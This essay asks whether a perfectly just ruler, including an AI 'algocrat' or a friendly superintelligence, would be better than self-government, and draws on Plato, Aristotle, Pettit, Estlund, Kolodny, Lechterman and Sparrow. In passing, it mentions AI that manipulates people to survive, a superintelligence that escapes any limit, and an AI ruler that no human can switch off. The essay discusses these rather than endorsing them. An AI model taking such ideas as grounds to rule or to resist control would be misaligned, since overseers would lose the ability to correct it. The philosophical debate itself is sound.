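# A perfectly just ruler, human or AI, compared with self-government

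## What the question asks

In this thought experiment from political philosophy, a ruler always decides justly and well. The question is whether people would still have reason to govern themselves and run their own lives, mistakes included. Plato's philosopher-king is the best-known candidate for such a ruler, and people now ask the same question about AI systems. In Cicero's *De re publica* (2.43), a dialogue from the 50s BC, the general Scipio remarks that a nation under a king lacks liberty even if the king is just, because liberty means having no master.

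In the same passage, Scipio calls kingship by far the best of the simple forms of government, as long as one ruler's justice and wisdom protect the citizens' safety, equal rights and tranquillity. But he has two objections to it. The first is that kingship is fragile, since one man's vices can overturn it, and a people that depends on one man's character lives in fear of an unjust successor. The second is that the people have no liberty, even under a good king. The thought experiment removes only the first objection.

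We don't know how Cicero would have defended the second, because the manuscript breaks off in the middle of the remark. Some fifteen lines are missing, and the remark's closing words are a restoration. Kennedy (2014) argues in *Cicero, Roman Republicanism and the Contested Meaning of Libertas* that freedom from anyone's unchecked power is not the working ideal of Cicero's political dialogues. It is safer to read the remark as a clear statement of a position than as a summary of what Cicero believed.

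In this report, a perfect ruler is a person, council or machine that is just, benevolent and correct in every decision. The alternative is self-government, in which people make the decisions that bind them, individually about their own lives and jointly about common affairs. The usual complaints about tyrants (cruelty, theft, favouritism, incompetence) do not apply to a perfect ruler.

If a law is correct partly because the people chose it, no ruler could get it right by decree, and a perfect ruler would have to hand the decision back to them. The thought experiment therefore requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls procedure-independent standards, by which a decision is good or bad regardless of who made it. Someone who doubts that such standards exist for a given decision will also doubt that any ruler could be perfect at making it.

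### A town and one of its residents

A hypothetical town of 10,000 adults has to set a budget every year, and this year it has money either to repair the bridge or to reopen the swimming pool. One resident, Marta, is nineteen and has to choose between training as a nurse and taking over the family bakery. Left to themselves, the residents will get the budget wrong in some years, and Marta may well choose the career that suits her less. A perfect ruler could make both decisions and would make them correctly, perhaps choosing the bridge for the town and nursing for Marta.

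The budget is a collective decision, made for a group and meant to bind every member. Marta's career is mostly her own affair. John Stuart Mill thought the line between the two mattered a great deal. He held that in matters that concern only oneself, all the errors a person is likely to make are a lesser evil than letting others impose what they think good. The line is hard to draw, though, since the street loses its bakery if Marta becomes a nurse. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called where to draw it a matter of argument, "indeed of haggling".

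An argument for letting Marta choose her own career does not automatically justify letting the town vote. One common argument connects the two through the idea that each person ought to be master of his or her own life. On this view, everyone should have an equal say in laws and public spending because these shape everyone's life. A group also has a right to make bad decisions about what its members share, just as a person has a right to make some bad decisions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main difficulty, which is that people who lose a vote have not governed themselves. If Marta wanted the pool and the majority chose the bridge, her neighbours have imposed the bridge on her, much as the ruler would have. Only a unanimous decision would avoid this, but towns hold votes because their residents disagree.

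The two decisions also differ in how much say Marta would lose to a ruler and in whom a mistake would harm. She has full say over her career, and a ruler who assigned careers would take all of it. On the budget, she would lose only one vote in 10,000. A bad career choice mainly harms her, while a bad budget also harms the people who voted against it and children who had no vote.

### What there is to compare

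Most of the dispute is easier to follow if three questions are kept separate. The first is how good the decisions are, such as whether the bridge holds and whether the money goes where it does the most good. The second is the people's standing, meaning whether their say settles anything or someone else decides for them. The third is how living under each form of government changes the people. After thirty years in which no resident has had to read a budget, a town may have excellent finances and nobody who understands them. Mill's objection to a good despot is largely about this third question.

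Defenders of liberty often confuse the last two. Berlin accused Mill of confusing the claim that freedom from coercion is good in itself with the claim that freedom breeds bold and original characters. The second is a claim about cause and effect, so historical evidence could refute it without refuting the first.

By definition, a perfect ruler makes better decisions than the residents would. Whether its rule is also better for their character is a further question. It may well be, since a benevolent ruler would count passivity as a harm and so would leave the residents some decisions for practice, as a teacher leaves sums to pupils. But the residents would then be deciding by permission, on matters the ruler had chosen as suitable for them, and their standing would be no higher than before.

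### Ruler, adviser, agent, servant

Someone who decides perfectly does not have to rule the town. They could serve it in several roles, which differ in whether the residents must follow their judgment and whether the residents can remove them.

A ruler gives commands. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined command as telling someone to do or not do something, with no reason expected beyond the speaker's will. He contrasted it with counsel, in which the speaker gives reasons based on the benefit to the hearer. People can bind themselves to obey a command, but they cannot be obliged to follow counsel. If Marta had a perfect adviser instead of a perfect ruler, she would hear that nursing suits her better, and why, but could still choose to bake bread.

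An agent decides in other people's place, on terms that they set. Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) describes the legislature this way. It holds the power to make laws in trust for certain ends, and the people keep the power to remove or alter it when it acts against that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob will refuse if she asks for them tonight, but he answers to her, and she can have them back tomorrow. The town's equivalent is a hired manager who writes the budget and whom the residents can dismiss at the end of the year.

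A servant carries out orders. The residents choose the bridge, and the servant finds the cheapest sound way to repair it.

Letting an agent decide is delegation, and delegation is revocable if one can take the decision back. Locke argued that the people may remove a legislature that has betrayed its trust, but a perfect agent would never do so. He even allowed that people who find a good and wise ruler may see no need to set precise limits on that ruler's power. So anyone who wants the town to be able to dismiss a perfect manager must want a power to dismiss without cause, and needs a reason for it other than the fear of betrayal.

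These roles are defined by their powers, which can change while the title stays the same. For example, if the residents adopt every draft budget without reading it, their adviser is close to ruling them.

### Three kinds of liberty

Scipio spoke of liberty without defining it. Philosophers now use the word in at least three senses, and the perfect ruler takes away more liberty in some senses than in others.

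Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. It depends on how much a government interferes, which Berlin insisted is a separate question from who governs. A liberal-minded despot might leave people more personal freedom than a democracy would. Marta keeps nearly all her negative liberty if the ruler writes the town's budget and leaves careers alone, but she loses a good deal of it if the ruler also assigns careers, even if the nursing job she is assigned suits her well.

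Positive liberty is control over one's own life. Berlin traced it to the wish to be "deciding, not being decided for". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), some philosophers also attribute it to whole communities. On this view, a society is free when it determines its own course, and its members are free by taking part. A perfect ruler seems to remove both the individual and the communal form.

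One could deny this by claiming that Marta's true self, wiser than the one who wants the bakery, has already chosen nursing, so the ruler who makes her a nurse is setting her free. Berlin thought this the most dangerous argument in the subject. He accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her, but he objected that saying she has therefore willed it, and is not being coerced, equates what she would choose if she were different with what she does choose. A perfect ruler would be right about what is good for Marta, but that would not make the choice hers. Berlin was suspicious of how dictators had used positive liberty, but he did not reject it; Wikipedia's article *Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes a later remark in which he called democratic self-government "something valuable in itself".

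Republican liberty is the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes this liberty as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose imperial masters mostly leave it alone. After independence, its new government passes more laws than the empire did. By the negative measure the people have become less free, which many find hard to believe. On the republican view, the residents of the town lose liberty on the day a ruler takes power over them, before the budget changes.

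Some defenders of negative liberty dispute that this third kind is really separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people under arbitrary power are less free only because they are more likely to face interference. The perfect ruler is a useful case for this dispute because the risk of unjust interference is zero, so anyone who still thinks the residents are unfree must have a reason other than that risk.

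### What the stipulation of perfection does

Something has instrumental value when it is good for the sake of something else, as exercise is good for the sake of health. It has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that if we keep asking what is good about a thing, and then what is good about that, we must eventually reach something whose goodness does not come from anything else.

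Self-government has instrumental value because rulers who need votes have to attend to voters' interests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In most real arguments, this protective value is so large that it hides any other value self-government may have. Under a perfect ruler, nobody in the town would go hungry through neglect, so people would not need the vote for protection, and one can ask whether self-government is still valuable. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a similar test for intrinsic value, which was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and judge whether its existence would still be good.

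An instrumentalist about democracy thinks that only results can justify it. Anyone who thinks self-government also has value apart from its results still has to say how much. If the residents decided as well as the ruler, even a little such value would make self-government better. But they decide less well, so in the year they choose the pool and the bridge fails, that value has to outweigh the loss of the bridge.

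The test removes the need for self-government as protection, but citizens may still benefit from practice in deciding, which a faultless budget does not give them. Isolating values in this way may also be a mistake. Shelly Kagan's "Rethinking Intrinsic Value", whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, argues that a thing's intrinsic value may sometimes depend on its instrumental value. A retired lifeboat may be worth preserving for its own sake because of the rescues it made. If the intrinsic value of self-government depends in part on the protection it gives, it would lose some of that value in a world without bad rulers, and a conclusion about that world might not apply to ours.

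### Never wrong, unable to be wrong, and seldom wrong

"Perfect" may mean that the ruler never does wrong or that the ruler could not. Cicero also says, in his eighth *Philippic* of 43 BC, that even under a mild master the misery is that he could be a tyrant if he chose (the quotation site WIST, 2025, gives several translations). This objection applies to a ruler who could become a tyrant but never chooses to, but not to one who is incapable of it. Scipio's remark applies to both.

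A third version, in which the ruler makes a few mistakes, matters most in practice. No person or machine is known to be perfect, and the residents could not recognise a perfect ruler if they had one. Even a ruler who errs in 1.5% of decisions, with each mistake independent of the others, would have about a one in twenty chance of making 200 decisions without an error. The residents would also need to be good enough judges to tell that all 200 were right.

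If the ruler can make mistakes, self-government is again valuable as a protection against them. Say the town faces 200 decisions a year, of which the residents would get 20 wrong and the ruler 2. A defender of self-government has to explain what makes it worth 18 extra mistakes a year, and a defender of the ruler has to explain who will notice the ruler's 2 mistakes and who can undo them. Counting mistakes is not enough to settle the question, because one of the ruler's might be a decision to stop inspecting the bridge or to end the residents' right of appeal. The threshold of error is the highest error rate at which handing over a decision is still justified, and it therefore depends on what is at stake and on whether the town can take the decision back. Residents may allow more mistakes from a manager they can dismiss in December than from a ruler they can never remove.

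## The case for rule by whoever decides best

Most sick people would rather have a doctor choose their treatment than put it to a vote. The oldest argument for a perfect ruler applies the same reasoning to government. If ruling well takes knowledge that few people have, then those few should rule.

### Plato's doctor

Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, compares a city to a badly run ship. The shipmaster, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but slightly deaf, short-sighted and no great navigator. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist that nobody can teach it. They dismiss the one real navigator, who studies the winds and the stars, as a useless stargazer. Plato adds that people who need governing must go to whoever knows how to govern, just as the sick, rich or poor, must go to the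 doctor.

A fuller argument comes in Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold Fowler's translation of 1925, where a visitor questions a young man about kingship. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ruling is a science, and its purpose is to benefit the people ruled.
2. Very few people can master it. A city of a thousand men could not produce fifty first-rate draughts players, the young man says, let alone fifty kings. A crowd could not learn the science at all.
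3. A doctor is someone who treats patients with knowledge and for their benefit. It makes no difference whether the patients are willing, whether the doctor is rich, or whether the treatment follows written rules.
4. So the only true government is one whose rulers have the science of ruling and use it for the people's good, with or without laws and with or without the people's consent.

The visitor accepts that such rulers may even kill or banish citizens if that makes the city better. He argues that a ruler who forces people to act more justly does them no wrong, just as a doctor who forces a better treatment on a patient makes no medical mistake.

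The young man finds government without laws hard to accept, so the visitor explains what is wrong with laws. A law sets one rule for everybody, though people differ and circumstances keep changing. A doctor who goes abroad leaves written instructions, but if he came home early and found that conditions had changed, it would be ridiculous to hold him to them. Someone who knew how to rule, and who could sit beside each person for life saying what was best, would never restrict himself by writing laws.

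For cities without such a ruler, the visitor recommends strict obedience to the law, though he knows how odd this is. He imagines an assembly that lets anyone speak about drugs and surgery, carves the majority's opinions on tablets, and prosecutes doctors who depart from them. These rules would ruin medicine, but an ignorant official who broke them for money or to please a friend would do even more damage. The visitor also says that no human being is as plainly born to rule as the ruler of a beehive. Plato therefore treats the perfect ruler as a standard and the rule of law as the second-best choice.

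He also explains why people resist the ideal. They do not believe that anyone could hold so much power without using it to harm whomever he liked, but they admit that they would welcome the right man if he appeared. Scipio directly denies this when he says that a people under a just king still lacks liberty.

The third premise is the weak one. It may be true that the patient's willingness has nothing to do with what makes someone a doctor. A surgeon who operates on a protesting patient may still be a very good surgeon, but it doesn't follow that the operation was permissible. Plato needs a further reason to move from who has the skill to who may use it on whom.

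### Aristotle's exception

Aristotle, in Book III of the *Politics*, gives a series of arguments against kings and then makes an exception for the perfect one.

Several of the arguments concern judgment. A crowd of ordinary people may together judge better than one excellent man, just as a feast to which many people bring dishes is better than one that a single person provides. A king also cannot oversee everything, so he will need helpers, and two good men are better than one. Other arguments concern corruption. A large group is harder to corrupt than one man, as a large body of water is harder to spoil than a small one. Anger can warp one man's judgment, but a whole people is unlikely to lose its temper at the same moment, and law is free of passion altogether.

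Aristotle also replies to Plato's comparison of rulers to doctors. He argues that doctors have no motive to mistreat their patients, because they earn their fee by curing them, whereas officials do many things out of spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather follow a medical book.

In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund restates the argument about the feast with an entrance exam. The best candidate in a group would score higher by working with the next few best than by working alone. So even if one person is wiser than each of the others, that person should not necessarily decide alone. But Estlund also points out that the wise could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves, so the need for many voices in good discussion is not by itself a reason to give every speaker a vote.

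Aristotle makes an exception for someone whose virtue and political ability exceed everyone else's beyond comparison. He says that such a person is like a god among men and no longer part of the city, and that making laws for him would be ridiculous. The city could ostracise him, as Athens did when it banished men for some years for becoming too powerful. Aristotle sees some rough justice in ostracising a man for too much wealth or influence, but none in ostracising him for outstanding virtue. The citizens also could not ask such a man to take turns at ruling and being ruled, because that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. Aristotle concludes that the only course left is for everyone to obey him gladly and for him to be king for life.

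The exception is consistent with the rest of the book, because nearly all the arguments against kings assume that the king is flawed or roughly equal to his subjects. A perfect ruler does not take bribes or act in anger. If the ruler already knows everything the town's residents could contribute, their discussion adds nothing. Aristotle remarks that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, but this is at most a reason for a perfect ruler to ask the residents how the bridge suits them.

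One of his objections still stands. If the good always hold office, he says, everyone else goes without the honour it brings. He raises this before he discusses the exception and does not reconsider it there.

### Judging governments by their results

Plato's case for rule by whoever decides best needed a science of ruling, but an instrumentalist can reach the same conclusion just by comparing results. Most instrumentalists support democracy because they think it produces the best results. Landa and Pevnick, for example, argue in *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) that equality gives no significant reason to insist on elections over the main alternatives, and they defend representative government on instrumental grounds.

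The record of real rulers mostly supports the case for democracy. A run of good years is weak evidence of a good autocrat, although admirers of "benevolent autocrats" point to a few leaders who presided over very fast growth. The economist William Easterly found in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) that growth varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies.

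Jones and Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of the change was unrelated to the economy. Growth shifted after autocrats died, but not detectably after democratic leaders did. Across the whole sample, a leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Autocrats can therefore substantially raise or lower growth.

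*How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examines 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were about as common as chance would predict, while those with unusually bad growth were more common than chance would predict. The successful ones had mostly inherited growth that was already under way. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% over the following 25 years.

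These numbers are a good reason to distrust anyone who offers to be a benevolent autocrat, but they are not evidence against the thought experiment's perfect ruler. The rulers in the data fought for power or inherited it, and governed through officials and generals who had their own interests. The studies therefore measure how likely a country is to get a good ruler when nobody can vote the ruler out, while the thought experiment assumes that the town already has one. Growth is also only one of many results a just ruler would care about.

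An instrumentalist, who judges forms of government only by their results, has no reason to prefer voting if a ruler would do better on every result the instrumentalist counts. Those results can include the effects of voting on voters' knowledge and character, but the conclusion is the same if the ruler would do better on those too.

### Lechterman's algocrat

Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician* (2024), tests the main defences of democracy against an imagined "algocrat", an automated system that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He calls its rule algocracy. The algocrat has analysed everything ever digitised, including the scholarship on bias in such material, and corrects for the biases it finds. It knows what citizens want but does not have to do it, since it also judges which of their preferences deserve weight. Plato's visitor thought that nobody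 could sit beside each person for life and say what was best, but a machine could come close to doing so.

Lechterman first considers instrumentalists, who judge forms of government only by their results. They can object that present AI systems are biased and easy to hack, or that advanced ones might manipulate people in order to survive. He replies that these are problems with particular machines. If engineers solved them, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions over to AI as "a moral obligation", not just an option. This conclusion fits the instrumentalist position, because if only results count, the majority has no right to keep making mistakes at the expense of children and outvoted residents.

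Lechterman next considers the view that democracy matters because it is part of living together as equals. On this view, kings and oligarchs have more power than other people, which implies that everyone else is less wise or less worthy of consideration. Lechterman doubts that this objection works against the algocrat. Its intellectual superiority would be beyond dispute, it would not be a human being or a member of society, and it would not collect privileges as a plutocrat does. Marta would have the same political power as her neighbours. He concludes cautiously that the egalitarian argument "may be unable" to resist rule by the algocrat.

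The remaining objection is about autonomy. If a machine made the laws, citizens might feel like strangers in a society they had no part in making, even if the laws served them well. Lechterman thinks this is a real loss but is unsure how much it matters, and he expects that many people would accept it in exchange for a large reduction in injustice. He concludes that philosophers need to put the case for democracy on firmer foundations, but he does not recommend algocracy.

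His list of defences may be incomplete. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner argues that democracy has value because it lets citizens act for one another's sake by working together to establish just laws. If Marta votes for the bridge because her neighbours need it, she does something for them that she could not do under an algocrat, however good its bridges are. This isn't quite the same as equality or autonomy, both of which Kapelner considers too weak to support a firm commitment to democracy.

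### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) offers a more exact test of social equality than Lechterman, who gives the subject a paragraph. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy* (2023), by Daniel Sharp, explains that Kolodny thinks people have a basic claim against standing below someone else in a hierarchy, which consists of differences in power, authority or regard that nothing tempers. The state raises the problem acutely because its power is final and inescapable, yet it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

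Three of the things that can temper the state's power are especially relevant here:

- Impersonal reasons justify the arrangement.
- Officials have no more discretion than those reasons require.
- Everyone subject to the power has an equal opportunity to influence how the officials use it.

A human philosopher-king could perhaps meet the first condition. He would have trouble with the second, since Plato wanted him to rule unbound by laws. He would fail the third, because on this theory the residents would be his inferiors however well he treated them.

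Kolodny (2025) says in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. If so, the algocrat, unlike a human ruler, cannot be Marta's superior, because it is a machine. The residents would also have equal influence over the budget, because none of them would have any. Estlund (2007) makes a similar point in *Democratic Authority* about deciding laws by flipping a coin, which is perfectly fair because everyone is equally unable to change the outcome.

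So far Kolodny's theory supports Lechterman. But it also contains a principle that Sharp calls supersession, which holds that if one party controls how a second uses its power over a third, the third is subordinate to the first. If a company or ministry can retrain the algocrat, give it instructions or switch it off, the residents are subordinate to the people who work there, and the machine is only those people's instrument. If the residents control it together as equals, nobody is above them, but the machine is their agent rather than their ruler. So the algocrat can rule without giving the residents human superiors only if no human controls it. Avoiding the equality argument this way has a serious drawback, because a town that wanted to keep its equality under a machine's rule would have to give up any power to take the decision back.

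Kolodny's restriction to natural individuals may not settle the case of AI, because he was writing about collectives and artificial persons. The residents would obey the algocrat every day and bring their grievances to it, which looks much like an ongoing social relation. Sharp's main criticism is that Kolodny never says which human interests the claim against inferiority protects. A machine superior might threaten people's sense of themselves as agents too, if that is the interest at stake, but it would be harmless if the claim protects people against ranking below their neighbours.

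Someone who accepts all of Kolodny's position would find it especially hard to defend democracy against the algocrat. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy is justified because it realises a kind of autonomy or self-government. Lechterman thinks that justification is the only one that survives the algocrat's challenge. According to Sharp, *The Pecking Order* also leaves open the possibility that a society could avoid hierarchy without democracy.

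### Being right and being in charge

Estlund's best-known objection is to the step Plato skipped, from expertise to authority. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund says a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from medical knowledge. Most people have never consented to their government, so a political expert needs some other basis for authority, which Estlund defines as the moral power to create duties by giving commands.

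The distinction makes a practical difference in the town. If the ruler orders the residents to pay for repairs the bridge needs, they may well have a duty to pay, because people will otherwise get hurt. But they would have had that duty before the ruler spoke, and the order adds nothing to it if the ruler has no authority.

Estlund requires that the justification for a government be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, and a view can be mistaken and still qualify. He does not require that everyone consent to the government, or even accept the case for it, because that would give a veto to people who are crazy or vicious, including those who think their own race should rule. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine alone cannot justify coercing them. Likewise, a ruler's wisdom alone cannot justify coercing people who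 reasonably doubt it.

Estlund accepts that good decisions matter. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but would not if juries decided at random. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and it has to be the most accurate procedure among those that all qualified points of view can accept. A procedure outside that group may be more accurate still. Estlund can therefore grant that the perfect ruler would make fewer mistakes than the town and still deny that it has a right to rule.

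Critics have attacked the requirement itself. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), calls it close to a circular defence of democracy, and says that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". His criticism has some force, because Plato rejected majority rule for reasons that were neither crazy nor vicious, and it isn't obvious why his point of view should fail to qualify. If it does qualify, democracy has the same problem as rule by a philosopher-king.

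In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan grants for the sake of argument that restricting the vote to competent people violates Estlund's requirement and is to that extent unjust. But he thinks subjecting people to the decisions of incompetent voters is a worse injustice. If he is right, Estlund has given a reason against expert rule, but a large enough gain in the quality of decisions could outweigh it.

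Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, tries to do without the requirement. He thinks the only plausible way to justify authority by expertise is to show that obeying the expert makes up for people's own unreliability, which is close to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. This works only if a policy of obedience does not bring back much the same problem. Residents who judge budgets too badly to write one may also judge rulers too badly to know which one to obey.

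Both Estlund's objection and Viehoff's condition depend on how well the residents can recognise a good ruler, and in real cases there is plenty of room for doubt. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that many political questions are so complex that nobody has robust expertise in them. Estlund shows how someone can accept that an expert is knowledgeable and still doubt that the expert would rule well. He accepts that education generally helps people to govern wisely, but says the educated members of a society might share prejudices that cancel the benefit. Residents could raise the same objection to an AI ruler, however much it had read.

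But if the ruler's perfection were so evident that only a crazy or vicious person could deny it, its claim to rule would be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and Estlund's objection would no longer apply. Anyone who still did not want to live under such a ruler would need a reason unrelated to its credentials.

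## Freedom under a kind master

Republicans, the philosophers who define liberty as the absence of domination, object to the power of a perfect ruler, however good the ruler's credentials. Their standard example is a kindly master's slave, who may go years without being struck or given an order but is still a slave. Scipio made the same point in his remark about the just king.

### Pettit's three conditions

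Most of the modern debate starts from a definition that Philip Pettit gave in 1997. In the version that Gädeke (2020) quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, domination has three parts:

1. One party is able to interfere with another.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. Its power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, attach a penalty to it, deceive the person about it, or credibly threaten any of these. Having the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if it is never used. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions still dominates them when letting them speak freely at election time, because they speak with the employer's permission.

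Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, so that whoever holds it can interfere or not, at will. A perfect ruler's power is arbitrary in this sense, even though the ruler never makes capricious or unfair decisions, which is what the word usually implies. Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled", as Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

The most important choices are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and choosing work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domination comes in degrees and does not require total power. A ruler that could assign careers dominates Marta in an important choice even if it leaves her in the bakery, because she works there only with its permission. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) compare the wives of kind and cruel husbands in the nineteenth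 century. A kind husband's wife was better off, but both wives could do as they liked only as long as their husbands remained well disposed.

Every state interferes with its citizens by making laws, so republicans have to explain why citizens are not all slaves of the state. Pettit argued in 1997 that a decision is not arbitrary if the people it affects can contest it when it does not reflect their interests or ideas, and that the challenge must be able to succeed. If the ruler reads every complaint and replies wisely, but nothing happens when the residents remain unconvinced, they cannot contest its decisions in Pettit's sense.

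Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test concerns reasons, not feelings, so a brave slave does not pass it by being defiant.

The perfect ruler poses a problem for this test because its residents seem to pass. They have no reason to fear a ruler that never does wrong, or to flatter one that would decide the same way regardless. Lovett and Pettit say that the test is only meant to show whether someone has enough protection against a power already known to exist, just as fading spots show recovery only in a child who had measles. But the ruler's power does exist, and the residents still seem to pass. A republican could answer that living by another's permission is itself a reason for deference, but then the test relies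 on the idea it was supposed to support.

### Well-kept pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from this remark in "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023). He is criticising the project of making sure that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, would care about human interests. His argument runs roughly as follows:

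1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have that power over everyone, because it could outwit any attempt to limit it.
3. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do but not what it can do.
4. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, even if it let them do almost anything they liked.

A benevolent ruler may leave people alone but still has the power to interfere with them, just as an owner who gives a dog the run of the house can still take that freedom away.

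Sparrow considers a machine that would ask people what they wanted and then do it. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they are not persuaded, by overthrowing it if necessary. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so its official role makes little difference. An adviser that could take over a town whenever it liked would already be the town's master.

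Sparrow's argument depends mostly on its second premise, which he takes from the writers he is criticising and calls "an article of faith" among them. The argument does not apply to a machine that people can reliably switch off. Gädeke might resist it for another reason, since she thinks it is too broad to define domination as a bare capacity to interfere. According to Kolodny, she does not count power that rests purely on personal resources, like a mugger's, as domination, because it expresses no difference in social status. The town's ruler holds an office and so would dominate the residents on her account too, but it is less clear that a machine would if it held no office and its power came only from its intelligence.

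Sparrow also predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence, as dogs do to their owners, in case it stopped being kind. This is plausible for a machine that might stop, but the perfect ruler never will. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to give up their freedom and become an AI's pets, though he regards the prospect as a threat.

### Would not, could not, could be stopped

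A ruler that never wants to act against the residents is different from one that can't, and both are different from one the residents could stop.

Republicans do not accept goodwill as a safeguard, even when it rests on firm moral conviction. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit argues that someone who thinks interference is wrong might still interfere out of weakness or malice. This is a good reason to worry about human masters, but a perfect ruler is neither weak nor malicious.

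Sparrow discusses a superintelligence that is guaranteed never to want to act against humanity. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. An ordinary master might come to want to harm them, whereas this superintelligence is certain never to.

Pettit separates two grounds for concern about another's power. The first varies with the probability that the other will interfere, and the second remains as long as the power exists, however small that probability is. A perfect ruler removes the first and leaves only the conviction that nobody should need another's permission to live their own life. Some people find this conviction just as compelling without the risk of interference, while others see no remaining reason for concern. Further argument seems unlikely to change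 either group's mind.

Sparrow thinks that freedom would survive under a machine designed so that it could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that such a machine would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose these limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that its fixed idea of human interests might differ from people's own. Pettit's earlier work partly supports the idea that such a machine could leave people free. Simpson reports that Pettit accepts an internal check if it is disabling, as a phobia is. For example, a guard with a paralysing fear of dogs has no real power to enter a yard with a dog in it.

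Marta's freedom depends largely on what the ruler cannot do. A ruler that cannot act against her interests can still make her a nurse without giving her a say, because nursing is in her interests. Pettit's 1997 account required power to track people's interests "according to their own judgements". To be free in her choice of career, Marta needs a ruler that cannot override her judgment and so would have to let her bake. This condition is harder to meet for the budget, because the residents disagree about it and any decision overrides somebody's judgment.

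Republicans also disagree about who has to control a power. Lovett and Pettit report that some require the person affected to control it, directly or indirectly, while others accept well-designed legal or constitutional limits. Limits built into a machine might satisfy those who accept constitutional limits. The others could object that the residents would be living under rules an engineer had chosen.

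### Carter and Kramer on probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both defend negative liberty, think that the probability of interference explains what is wrong with domination. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) sets out the view. A person's freedom depends on possible as well as actual interference, with each possibility weighted by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. It also depends on which actions the person can combine. A slave who keeps his master friendly by flattery may be able to go to market or speak his mind, but not both. He is therefore less free than he looks, even if nobody ever uses force against him.

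The disagreement with republicans is about the chance of interference, which is the chance that someone will want to interfere times the chance that they would succeed if they did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Marta's neighbours will want to stop her opening the bakery, and a 5% chance that the courts would let them if they did. Her risk is 0.5%. Under a perfect ruler that leaves careers alone, her risk is zero, because the ruler would certainly succeed if it wanted to stop her, but there is no chance that it will want to.

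On Carter and Kramer's view, the ruler leaves Marta slightly freer than her neighbours do. Republicans compare the chances of success, 5% and 100%. Lovett and Pettit want protection that makes non-interference as likely as possible even if the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely such a turn is.

The two views recommend much the same institutions for real rulers because, as Kramer points out, the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. The views diverge when a ruler has great power but the risk of oppression is negligible. Liberals reply that such cases are unrealistic and that, if one did occur, there would be no reason to call the ruler's subjects unfree.

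Pettit's answer, as Goldwater (2020) explains in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, is that slavery and unfreedom are connected by definition, because a slave lacks the status of a free person whatever the master does. Carter and Kramer think the connection is only an empirical fact, and they think the same about democracy promoting freedom better than fascism does. Their view is consistent, though many people will find it uncomfortable.

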